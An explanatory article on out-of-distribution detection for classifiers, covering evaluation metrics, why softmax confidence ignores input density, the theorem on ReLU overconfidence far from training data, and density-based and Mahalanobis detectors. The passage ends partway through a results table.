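# Out-of-distribution detection: estimating how probable an input is given the training data

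## What out-of-distribution detection is and which probability it estimates

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained machine-learning model comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. Inputs from the same distribution are in-distribution (ID). The usual setting is classification, in which a model learns from a finite set of labelled examples, the training data D, and then assigns classes to new inputs. This normally relies on the assumption that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, but outside the laboratory they often don't. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. The classifier has no "not food" class, so it labels a selfie as one of its dishes unless a separate check catches it.

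The same mistake has worse consequences in a car. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a traffic-sign recogniser built for the European market that encounters a Chinese sign. The engineers' argument that the car is safe covers only the conditions they designed it for, so the car needs a way to detect when it has left those conditions.

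Many out-of-distribution detection methods estimate, explicitly or implicitly, how probable an input is given the training data. This is easy to confuse with a classifier's output, which estimates how probable each label is given the input.

### From an input to a verdict

A neural-network classifier passes an input x, such as an image, through a stack of layers. The activations in a late layer form a vector, the features of the input. The network uses these features to compute one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The class probability for label y is written p(y|x), and the classifier predicts the label with the highest one. The decision boundary, also called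 the decision surface, is the set of points where the two highest-scoring classes tie.

Because the exponential grows so fast, small changes in the logits can change the probabilities a lot. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, therefore warn against expecting evenly spread probabilities on an unfamiliar input. A network will usually predict a class with some confidence even when none of its classes fits.

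A detector also computes a single number for each input, the detection score, and compares it with a threshold. If higher scores mean stranger inputs, the detector flags inputs whose scores reach the threshold and accepts the rest. The score can be computed from the input, the output or anything the network computes in between. The choice of threshold depends on whether a false alarm or a miss is worse.

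### Measuring a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that never flags anything is nearly always right if nearly all test inputs are ID. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input is scored as more unusual than a random ID input. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. An AUROC well below 50% means that the score tends to rank ID inputs as more unusual than OOD inputs.

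AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one, so researchers also report the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, where lower is better. Yang and colleagues count ID inputs as positives and set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of them. The false positive rate is then the share of OOD inputs that the detector also accepts. If OOD inputs are the positives, it is instead the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Swapping the roles changes this rate but not AUROC, so comparing false positive rates between papers requires checking which inputs each paper counts as positives.

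Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are. Lust and Condurache (2020) point out in *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* that test sets usually contain equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs. If only one input in a thousand is OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs raises about fifty false alarms for every OOD input it detects, even if the AUROC is high. Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which changes with these proportions.

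### Kinds of shift

"A different distribution" covers at least two situations. Under semantic shift, the new inputs belong to classes absent from training, like the selfie among the dishes. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different. Hodge and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs, while p(y|x) stays constant. Their example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

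Most OOD research aims to detect semantic shift, where none of the classifier's labels is correct. Under covariate shift, a correct label is still available, so it is less clear that the classifier should refuse the input. Lust and Condurache give the example of photographs of house numbers fed to a network trained on handwritten digits. One might well prefer the network to read these numbers rather than refuse them. Yang and colleagues make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where it can be sensible to refuse anything unlike the training data. What counts as OOD therefore depends partly on what the model is for.

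Researchers also distinguish far OOD inputs from near OOD inputs by how much they resemble the training data, though there is no sharp line between the two. Random noise is far OOD for a digit classifier, while posts from a newsgroup left out of training are near OOD for a classifier of newsgroup posts. "Far" here means far from the training data, and an input can be far from the data without being far from the decision boundary, or far from the boundary without being far from the data.

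### Three neighbouring problems

Lust and Condurache use an idea they call the generalization area to connect OOD detection with two literatures that had developed separately from it. They define the problem space as all images that show a valid instance of one of the classes. The generalization area is the part of that space where the network's decisions are reasonably correct, on both training inputs and new ones, and its edge is the generalization envelope. In their view, every detector is an attempt to determine whether an input lies inside this area, and the fields differ in the kind of outside input they look for.

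Research on predictive uncertainty deals with doubt about which label is right, and looks for ID inputs that the classifier is likely to get wrong. These inputs tend to lie close to the decision boundary, where a small error in the boundary or a little noise is enough to put them on the wrong side. OOD detection looks for inputs that differ from the training data in some general way. They may fall outside the problem space or far out in the tail of the distribution represented by the training data. Lust and Condurache place them far from both the decision boundary and the training data.

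Adversarial example detection looks for inputs that someone has slightly altered to make the classifier err. In the best-known example, pixel changes too faint to notice make a network label a panda as a gibbon. Such inputs are often neither close to a boundary in feature space nor far from ID data. Some lie in what Lust and Condurache call low probability pockets, which are small areas in the middle of one class's region where training data were sparse and the network learned the wrong class.

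The division matters because a method that works on one kind of input can be useless on another. An ensemble, for example, is a group of separately trained networks whose disagreement serves as the score. Each network draws the boundary in a slightly different place, so the networks disagree on inputs near the boundary but agree on inputs far from it. Lust and Condurache conclude that methods built around the boundary cannot assign high uncertainty to inputs that lie far from every boundary and still outside the generalization area.

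The reasoning is sound for the inputs it describes, but it is unclear how many real OOD inputs fit that description. The survey supports its claim about location with only a two-dimensional sketch, and later measurements conflict with that claim.

The generalization area, where the network's answers are correct, also differs from the region where training data are common. The network may read the house number correctly and misread an ordinary handwritten digit. An ideal OOD detector set to catch covariate shift would still flag the house number and accept the misread digit, because OOD detection concerns where an input came from, not whether the answer is correct. Assessing whether a particular answer is right also requires predictive uncertainty.

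Other researchers define the scope of OOD detection differently. Zhao, Cao and Lin (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data*, class adversarial examples as OOD inputs with covariate shift, but use the term "OOD detection" only for detecting semantic shift.

### What a class probability leaves out

Why can a classifier be nearly certain about an input unlike anything in its training data? Bayes' rule gives the answer:

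p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(x|y) is the density of x among members of class y, p(y) is how common the class is, and p(x) is the overall density of x, which is the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over all the classes. If x were a thousand times rarer in every class, each numerator p(x|y) p(y) would shrink by a factor of a thousand, and so would their sum p(x), leaving the ratio unchanged. Any factor common to all classes cancels in this way, so the class probability shows how the classes compare at x but contains no information about how rare x is.

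The softmax has the same property. Adding 10 to each of the logits 3, 1 and 0 leaves the probabilities at 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Ordinary classifier training scores the model only on those probabilities, so it doesn't determine the part common to all the logits.

In a one-dimensional example, two equally likely classes have normal distributions with standard deviation 1, one centred at −2 and the other at 2. The decision boundary is at x = 0. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the right-hand class given x is 1/(1 + e^(−4x)), and the overall density is the average of the two class densities.

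| Input x | Probability of the right-hand class | Density of the input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.20 |
| 10 | almost 1 | about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The point x = 10 lies eight standard deviations from the nearest centre, so in practice neither class would ever produce it. Yet the class probability is higher there than at the centre of the right-hand class, and it gets closer to 1 as x increases.

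Suppose we build a detector from each column and set both to accept 95% of ID inputs. The density detector then flags inputs below about −3.65 or above about 3.65, at the outer edges of the two classes. The class-probability detector flags the strip between the classes, from about −0.43 to 0.43, where neither class reaches a probability of about 0.85. It accepts everything else, including x = 10 and x = 10,000. If OOD inputs come from a third class centred at 10 with the same spread, the density detector has an AUROC of almost 100%. The class-probability detector has an AUROC of almost 0%, because nearly every OOD input has a higher top class probability than nearly every ID input.

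The density detector can also fail, for example on a narrow third class centered at x = 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The density there is about 0.054, lower than at most ID inputs, so the AUROC is still about 94%. But the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is about 0.052, so every input from the new class passes and the false positive rate is 100%. A class-probability detector would have caught them all. AUROC can therefore be high even when a detector misses every OOD input at the threshold in use.

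### Estimating the density from data

In the example the two bell curves were given. In practice one has only D, and has to estimate the input density, p(x|D), from it. The usual way in is a family of distributions p(x|θ), where θ stands for the adjustable parameters, such as the centres and spreads of the curves. Many values of θ are compatible with the same finite data. The full Bayesian answer averages over them, weighting each by how probable it is given D:

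p(x|D) = ∫ p(x|θ) p(θ|D) dθ

For a large model nobody can compute this integral exactly, so the common shortcut is to fit a single θ and use p(x|θ) in place of the average. The two can differ considerably far from the data. Suppose each class in the example has only five training points, with averages of −2 and 2. Suppose also that the variance of each class is known to be 1 and that all positions of the centres were equally plausible beforehand. Averaging over the possible centres then amounts to raising each variance from 1 to 1.2, which makes the density at x = 10 about 190 times higher than the single fitted θ gives. Both densities are still so small that a detector would flag the input either way. With 5,000 points per class, the difference at x = 10 falls below 1%.

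For photographs, finding a good family p(x|θ) is the harder part. Some image models that estimate p(x) have given unfamiliar images higher likelihood than familiar ones.

### Novelty detection, the older name

Engineers were using input densities in this way long before the term "OOD detection" came into use, and they called the task novelty detection. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, argued that novel inputs are an important potential source of error in neural networks in routine use, and tested a quantitative measure of novelty on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the "normal" states of a system and used a threshold on it to mark new data as novel. They used the method to find epileptic seizures in a medical recording.

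The clearest early example is *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* (Smyth, 1993), which monitored a 34-metre antenna in California, one of those NASA uses to track spacecraft. Smyth used a neural network to sort sensor readings into four states: normal operation and three common faults. But an antenna can fail in thousands of ways, most too rare to model one by one, and a network that learns class probabilities directly has "no built-in mechanism" for recognising data unlike its training data. Smyth therefore added a fifth state for everything else and estimated the density of the readings with a mixture of ten Gaussians. Density is harder to estimate with more inputs, so the mixture used only the two most informative of the twelve features.

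For two minutes during the test, the combined system put the readings in the fifth state. Smyth checked the raw sensor data and found large transients of unknown origin. A network without the density model also detected a problem at that moment, but classified it as one of the faults it had been trained on. Smyth then tested the combined system on known faults that had been left out of the network's training, and it recognised every one as new. The paper gives no count of these further tests, so their result is encouraging but not conclusive.

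Smyth's method also shows what a density threshold means. To compute the probability of the unknown state by Bayes' rule, one has to say how unknown inputs are distributed, and Smyth used a flat density over a bounded range. Call its height u. The unknown state is then more probable than all the known ones together exactly when

p(x|known) < u × p(unknown) / p(known)

This is a density threshold whose level is set by assumptions about how often unknown inputs occur and how widely they are spread. In the one-dimensional example, suppose unknown inputs make up 1% of the total and are spread evenly from −20 to 20. The threshold is then about 0.00025, and the detector flags inputs beyond roughly ±5.65. Smyth admitted that choosing a density for data of unknown origin is "basically ill-posed", and picking a threshold by hand hides this problem without solving it.

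OOD detection is related to anomaly detection and open-set recognition. Anomaly detection tests only whether an input departs from the normal data, without sorting the normal data into classes. Open-set recognition requires a classifier to label inputs from known classes correctly and reject those from unknown ones. Yang and colleagues regard it as the same underlying problem as OOD detection, although open-set tests hold out some classes of one dataset and OOD tests use inputs from other datasets.

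### A baseline without a density

Yang and colleagues date the term "OOD detection" to 2017 and trace the research to a detector that Hendrycks and Gimpel had proposed a few months earlier. The detector scores each input by its maximum softmax probability, the largest of the class probabilities p(y|x), and flags inputs with low scores. It does not estimate a density. The cancellation of p(x) suggests that this score should not work at all on inputs far from the training data.

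On real networks it worked fairly well. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained ordinary classifiers for images and text, fed them inputs from elsewhere and recorded both the AUROC and the classifier's average confidence on the OOD inputs. A selection of their results:

| Training data | OOD inputs | AUROC | Mean confidence on OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
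| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| MNIST | Letters in printed typefaces | 85% | 92% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 75% | 65% |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |

In the row for noise, the digit classifier is on average 91% confident about pure static. Its confidence still separates static from digits 90% of the time because it is usually even more confident about real digits. A high threshold can detect this difference, but a user who read "91%" as the chance of a correct answer would be badly misled.

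The baseline works on these datasets because the trained networks happened to give lower top probabilities to unfamiliar inputs. Nothing in Bayes' rule explains why they did, and the pattern is not guaranteed to hold for other networks or inputs. In the one-dimensional example, the same score ranked distant inputs almost perfectly backwards. The score also picked out ordinary mistakes, with an AUROC of 97% for separating wrongly classified digits from correctly classified ones. In practice, the baseline therefore responds to both predictive uncertainty and OOD inputs, and a user cannot tell from the score which of the two caused an input to be flagged.

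The last two rows show the difference between far and near OOD for a classifier that labelled parts of speech in newspaper text. Weblogs are closer in style to newspaper prose than tweets are, and the detector was not much better than guessing on them. But resemblance to the training data doesn't fully determine how well a detector works. When Hendrycks and Gimpel held out news topics from the Reuters collection, which would also count as near OOD, the AUROC was 92% in one test and 95% in another.

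Yang and colleagues sort later methods into four families: those that use a classifier's outputs, those that model the density of the data, those that measure distances (usually between feature vectors), and those that reconstruct the input and measure the error. Only the second family estimates a density explicitly, but distance methods can do so implicitly. For example, ranking inputs from nearest to farthest from the centre of a Gaussian, with distance measured in units of its spread, gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest density under that Gaussian.

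Lust and Condurache conclude that OOD methods analyse the probability of the input conditioned on the training data, and may therefore also cover regions far from the decision surface. The twelve OOD methods they list only partly fit this description. Two compute a likelihood for the input, and a third fits Gaussians to the network's features. Most of the others use the classifier's outputs or gradients, or train the network to respond differently to sample outliers. The statement describes the goal of OOD detection well, but to know whether it applies to a particular detector, one has to check whether p(x) has cancelled out of the score.

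## A theorem about ReLU classifiers far from their training data

In the one-dimensional example, a classifier derived from Bayes' rule and two known bell curves gave a class probability that approached 1 as x moved away from both classes. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the same thing almost always happens with ReLU networks, a very common type of neural network. Their theorem concerns the network's confidence, meaning its highest class probability, and it holds whatever data and training method produced the weights.

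### Why the network becomes affine

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The rest of a basic ReLU network only multiplies by weights and adds constants. Across all network inputs that give the same units positive input, each unit either always passes its input along unchanged or always outputs zero. The whole network therefore reduces to one affine function, f(x) = Vx + a, where V is a matrix with one row per class and a is a vector of constants.

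The inputs that share a pattern form a polytope, a convex and possibly unbounded region with flat sides. A network with N units has at most 2^N patterns, so there are finitely many polytopes. This is also true of networks with convolutional layers, residual layers, average or max pooling, or "leaky" ReLUs, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero.

For an input x, the points αx trace a ray from the origin as the number α grows. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot re-enter it, so the ray crosses only finitely many borders and stays in a single polytope after the last one. From there on, every logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. The same argument works for a ray from any other point.

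### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that in every polytope the rows of V are all different. Then for almost any input x there is a class k such that

e^(f_k(αx)) / Σ_r e^(f_r(αx)) → 1 as α → ∞

where f_k is the logit of class k and the sum runs over all K classes. In other words, scaling up x eventually pushes the confidence above any level short of 1.

To prove this, consider the polytope in which the ray ends up. The logit of class k there is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where v_k is the class's row of V. Let k be the class with the largest value of ⟨v_k, x⟩. Its lead over another class r is

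α⟨v_k − v_r, x⟩ + a_k − a_r

which grows linearly with α. The probability of class k is 1 divided by 1 + Σ e^(−lead), with the sum over the other classes, and every term in that sum shrinks to zero. "Almost any" excludes the directions in which two classes tie for the largest value, and a randomly chosen direction has probability zero of being one of them.

The condition on the rows matters because two classes with identical rows would keep a constant gap between their outputs, so neither could reach probability 1. Hein and colleagues find it "hardly imaginable" that a normally trained network violates the condition, unless its output is constant in that region anyway. They don't prove this, but their experiments support it: they could always scale up a random noise image enough to bring their trained networks to 99.9% confidence.

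### Temperature scaling

A common correction for overconfident classifiers is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant T before the softmax. With T above 1, the probabilities become more even. Take two classes whose logit gap grows by 0.5 per unit of distance along a ray:

| Distance | Logit gap | Confidence | Confidence with T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
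| 10 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 50 | almost 1 | 0.993 |
| 200 | 100 | almost 1 | 0.99995 |

Temperature scaling has only moved the same confidence values ten times further out. With two classes, it doesn't change how confidence ranks the inputs, so the AUROC stays the same. With more classes, the ranking can change, but confidence still approaches 1 far from the training data for any fixed T.

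Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique operating on the classifier's output can identify these inputs as OOD. This holds for detectors that treat a high class probability as a sign of familiarity, such as Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, but it is too strong if "output" includes the logits. Far along the ray, the logit gap is much larger than on ordinary inputs, so a detector that flagged abnormally large gaps would catch these inputs.

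### Units that measure distance to the training data

Hein and colleagues prove the opposite result for an older type of classifier, the radial basis function (RBF) network. It computes each logit as a weighted sum of bumps, with one bump centred on each training point x_l:

f_k(x) = Σ_l w_kl e^(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

The constant γ sets how narrow the bumps are. Far from all the training points, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are too, and the softmax gives each class a probability close to 1/K.

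This theorem also gives a distance. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let A be the largest of these totals. Every class probability is within ε of 1/K whenever

r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, all the probabilities lie between 0.09 and 0.11 once r exceeds 2.64, and between 0.099 and 0.101 once r exceeds 3.04.

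The RBF network behaves this way because it computes every logit from the training points. Kernel density estimation, a standard way to estimate p(x|D), also puts a Gaussian bump on each training point and then averages the bumps. The gap between any two RBF logits is at most a constant times this average, so confidence can be high only where the estimated input density is high enough. A ReLU network's weights also depend on D, but they don't limit the logits in this way away from the data.

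Low confidence from the RBF network does not always mean that an input is unlike the training data, because confidence is also low at the decision boundary between two well-represented classes. The network is also hard to use for images, because distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of how different two photographs are.

### Training for low confidence on noise

For images, Hein and colleagues kept the ReLU network and changed its training. In their simpler method, CEDA, half of each training batch consists of noise images, and the loss function penalises high confidence on them. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurred the result and restored its contrast. Their stronger method, ACET, searches for the change to each noise image that raises confidence most, altering each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and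 penalises confidence on the altered image.

The table gives mean confidence and AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%. For the last row, a search like ACET's, but with five times as many steps, maximised the confidence near each noise image.

| OOD inputs | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% / 85.0% | 32.7% / 97.8% | 26.3% / 98.1% |
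| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% / 85.6% | 76.1% / 85.0% | 76.4% / 85.2% |
| Noise | 82.5% / 82.7% | 10.0% / 100% | 10.0% / 100% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% / 3.5% | 98.5% / 3.2% | 11.2% / 99.9% |

Test error was 8.9% with ordinary training and with CEDA, and 8.4% with ACET, so neither method made the classifier less accurate. Both methods also helped with house numbers, which neither network had seen in training. They did not help with CIFAR-100, whose images look much more like the training data than noise does, or with photographs of classrooms and other unfamiliar objects. The training lowers confidence on noise and on some images that resemble it, but an estimate of p(x|D) would provide much more.

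The theorem still applies to the retrained networks. Hein and colleagues took 10,000 random noise images and measured the factor by which they had to scale each one to reach 99.9% confidence. The median factor for CIFAR-10 rose from 8.1 with ordinary training to 45.3 with ACET. For CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9.

### Guarantees from explicit densities

A guarantee at every distance requires a different model. Bayesian methods, which average over many plausible settings of the weights, are not always enough. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) note in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* that with two classes and a simple Gaussian approximation, the confidence converges to a constant below 1 but not necessarily to 1/2.

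Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, instead put the input density back into the classifier. Their method, CCU, fits one mixture of Gaussians to the training data and another to a large collection of miscellaneous photographs, which represents everything else. Bayes' rule turns the two densities into a probability that x is in-distribution:

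p(in|x) = p(x|in) / (p(x|in) + λ p(x|out))

The constant λ expresses how common OOD inputs are relative to ID inputs, and Meinke and Hein set it to 1. The final class probability is

p(y|x) = p(y|x, in) p(in|x) + (1/K)(1 − p(in|x))

where p(y|x, in) comes from an ordinary ReLU network. This resembles Smyth's extra state for unknown faults, with a fitted mixture in place of his flat density and with the probability of "unknown" shared out equally among the classes.

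Meinke and Hein require every Gaussian in the OOD mixture to be at least twice as wide as the widest one in the ID mixture. Far from the data, both densities approach 0, but the ID density does so much faster. As a result, p(in|x) tends to 0 and every class probability tends to 1/K, whatever the ReLU network outputs. The theorem also gives an explicit distance beyond which no class probability exceeds (1 + ε)/K.

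In the one-dimensional example, suppose the OOD density is a single Gaussian centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 10, and λ = 1. The confidence then falls from 0.92 at x = 2 to 0.53 at x = 5 and 0.50 at x = 10, where the original classifier was almost certain. It is also 0.50 at x = 0, on the decision boundary, so a user has to look at p(in|x) to tell whether an input is far from the training data or on the boundary between classes.

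On ordinary benchmarks, the densities did not improve detection. Meinke and Hein compared CCU with outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to have low confidence on the same miscellaneous photographs but fits no density. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 87.3% with ordinary training, 95.3% with outlier exposure and 94.2% with CCU. The improvement over ordinary training seems to come entirely from the miscellaneous photographs.

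The densities made a difference in a worst-case test. Around each of 200 noise images, Meinke and Hein computed a region in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 11% (1.1% for CIFAR-100), then searched that region for points where other detectors failed. With outlier exposure, every region contained a point on which the classifier was more confident than on the median ID image. CCU was certain to pass this test because the regions were defined by its own guarantee, but this doesn't invalidate the other methods' failures.

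Mixtures of Gaussians are too simple to describe photographs well. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) also acknowledge in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* that CCU gives no guarantee for inputs close to the training data. They replaced CCU's two densities with a small ReLU network trained to tell ID images from other images. A perfect network's output would equal the logarithm of the ratio between the densities of ID images and other images, each weighted by how common that kind of image is. The network therefore estimates this ratio without estimating either density.

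Meinke and colleagues kept the far-away guarantee by forcing all the weights in the small network's last layer to be negative. The features feeding into that layer are ReLU outputs, so they cannot be negative. If any of them grows along a ray, the output falls towards minus infinity and p(in|x) tends to 0. The same linear growth made the ordinary classifier overconfident. The guarantee fails on rays along which none of these features grows, but they found no such rays in the cases they checked.

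Their method also limits the damage from small alterations to OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as training data and house numbers as OOD inputs, the AUROC was 98.3%, and it provably stays above 53% even if an attacker changes every pixel of the OOD images by up to 0.01 to raise the classifier's confidence. That guaranteed minimum is barely better than chance, but an attack reduced an ordinary classifier's AUROC to 0.3%. The method left classification accuracy practically unchanged at 95.0%.

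### An extra class that grows faster

Another option is to give the classifier an extra class for everything unfamiliar and train it on miscellaneous images. This alone does not prevent high confidence in an original class far from the training data, because the extra class's logit also grows linearly and the logit of an original class may grow faster. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, solved this by computing the extra logit from the squares of the features, using only positive weights. Along a ray on which the features grow linearly, the extra logit grows quadratically and eventually exceeds all the others. They prove that, under a condition like the one in the original theorem, scaling up almost any input to a ReLU network far enough gives the extra class the highest logit.

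The extra class may overtake the others only far from the training data. Suppose two ordinary classes have logits 0.5t and 0 at distance t, and the extra class has logit 0.01t² − 5. At t = 50 the classifier still gives the leading class a probability of 0.993, and the extra class overtakes it only at about t = 58.5. Unlike the guarantees for RBF networks and CCU, this one doesn't specify the distance at which it takes effect, so detection at moderate distances depends on training.

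Rashid and colleagues tested both parts. They used random noise multiplied by 10,000 as the far-away inputs and six sets of OOD images as the realistic ones, averaging the results across the six sets. The table gives the share of OOD inputs that each detector accepted when it accepted 95% of ID inputs, with CIFAR-10 as the training data.

| Method | Far-away noise | Realistic OOD images |
|---|---|---|
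| Ordinary training | 100% | 51.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 11.7% |
| Extra class, ordinary logit | 20% | 5.7% |
| Extra class, squared features | 0% | 6.0% |

The 20% is an average over five runs with an error of plus or minus 20 points, which would result if one run accepted everything and the other four accepted nothing. Squaring the features removed the risk of a run accepting everything, but it made no difference on realistic images, where the improvement again came from training on miscellaneous images.

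### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that it does not apply directly to images, because every pixel lies between 0 and 1. A random noise image scaled up by 8.1, the median factor for CIFAR-10, is nearly five times as far from the origin as a completely white image, so it falls outside the valid pixel range. The theorem does apply directly to models that take unbounded measurements as input.

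Keeping images inside the box of permitted pixel values does not fully prevent high confidence on images very unlike the training data either. When Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled noise images back into that range, which turns most of their pixels white, the ordinarily trained networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them. ACET reduced this share to 3.4% for CIFAR-10 and to zero for MNIST and CIFAR-100, but only to 50.2% for the house-number classifier.

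The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network was, however, less confident on natural images from unfamiliar classes, with a mean confidence of 76% on CIFAR-100 compared with 95% on its own test images. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) use "far" to mean unfamiliar image datasets with bounded pixels, and report that softmax confidence reaches an AUROC between 75% and 99% on such data. Methods designed to improve on it typically add only 1 to 5 points.

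Pearce and colleagues also suggest why the baseline works, which Bayes' rule doesn't explain. A trained network's late layers respond to patterns that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar image rarely contains those patterns in the usual combinations, so its features tend to be smaller than a familiar image's. Smaller features shrink the logits and lower the confidence, much as a higher temperature would. Scaling an image up eventually makes the features larger, so the ray in the theorem leads away from where natural OOD images tend to be. In their diagnostic tests, overlap between the features of ID and OOD images caused more of the baseline's failures than high confidence from extrapolation did. How far natural OOD images lie from the boundary still has to be measured.

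The theorem also leaves out networks with layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations for each input separately. Rashid and colleagues note that it keeps the logits bounded. Batch normalisation does not, because it rescales by statistics from the training data. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied trained networks that are infinitely wide and predict numbers rather than classes. They proved that a single layer normalisation keeps the expected output bounded everywhere, while without one there are always training sets for which it grows without limit. The result depends on the training process, because some other weights that fit the data equally well still give arbitrarily large outputs.

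But bounded logits do not guarantee low confidence. If the gap between two classes' logits levels off at 10, the confidence levels off at 0.99995, and a detector based on confidence would still accept the input.

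## Gaussian densities fitted to a classifier's features

A detector can fit a density to a trained classifier's features without changing the classifier. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) fits one Gaussian per class, and many later detectors are variations on this method. The density is over the feature vector z rather than the image x, so it can't separate an unfamiliar image from a familiar one if the network gives both the same features. But a trained network groups its features by class, which makes a Gaussian a far more plausible model for them than for raw pixels.

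### Distance to the nearest class

To fit the detector, one passes the N training images through the network and records the features z_i of each. The average over the images of class c is the class mean μ_c. One covariance matrix S, shared by all the classes, describes how the features spread around their class means:

S = (1/N) Σ_i (z_i − μ_c(i))(z_i − μ_c(i))ᵀ

where c(i) is the class of image i. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a new feature vector z to class c is then

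d_c²(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The detection score is the smallest of these distances, and the detector flags inputs for which even the nearest class is too far away.

The inverse matrix S⁻¹ rescales distance by the spread in each direction. Suppose a class has mean (0, 0), a variance of 4 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second, and no correlation between them. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean, but the squared Mahalanobis distance is 2²/4 = 1 for the first and 2²/0.25 = 16 for the second, which lies four standard deviations from the mean. A detector that flags squared distances above 5.99 accepts 95% of inputs from this Gaussian. It accepts (2, 0) and flags (0, 2).

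The density of z within class c, with m features, is

p(z|c) = e^(−d_c²(z)/2) / ((2π)^(m/2) |S|^(1/2))

where |S| is the determinant of S. The denominator is the same for every class because S is. The class with the smallest distance is therefore the class with the largest density, and ranking inputs by smallest distance is the same as ranking them by largest class-conditional density. In the example, the density is about 0.097 at (2, 0) and 0.00005 at (0, 2), a ratio of e^7.5, or about 1,800.

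With a separate covariance for each class, the nearest class may not have the largest density. Suppose class A is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and class B is centred at 12 with a standard deviation of 10. The point 2 is two standard deviations from A and only one from B, but its density is 0.054 under A and 0.024 under B, because B spreads its probability over a much wider range. Sharing S also helps when each class has few training images. CIFAR-100 has 500 per class, and Lee and colleagues' residual network (ResNet) had 512 features. A covariance matrix estimated from 500 points in 512 dimensions has no inverse.

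The distance also works well on the rays from the theorem about ReLU networks, where the class probability approaches 1. Far along such a ray, the network's features change linearly, so the squared distance to every class grows quadratically and the estimated density falls to 0, unless the features stop changing.

### Input preprocessing and the combination of layers

Lee and colleagues added two refinements. The first changes the image before scoring it. The detector finds the nearest class, computes how the distance to that class depends on each pixel, and shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that reduces the distance. This reduces the distance for all inputs, so it helps only if the reduction is larger for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. Lee and colleagues observed this difference in their experiments but did not derive it.

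The second refinement is to use a weighted sum of scores from several layers. At the end of each block of the network, Lee and colleagues averaged every channel over the image, fitted class means and a shared covariance to these averages, and computed a score. Early layers were often better than the last one at detecting unfamiliar photographs, perhaps because later layers discard detail that doesn't help with classification.

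They trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers), and tested each on three other datasets. The table shows what each refinement contributed for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD inputs. ODIN is an earlier detector that adds a temperature and similar preprocessing to the baseline's maximum softmax probability.

| Detector | OOD inputs flagged when 95% of ID inputs pass | AUROC |
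|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
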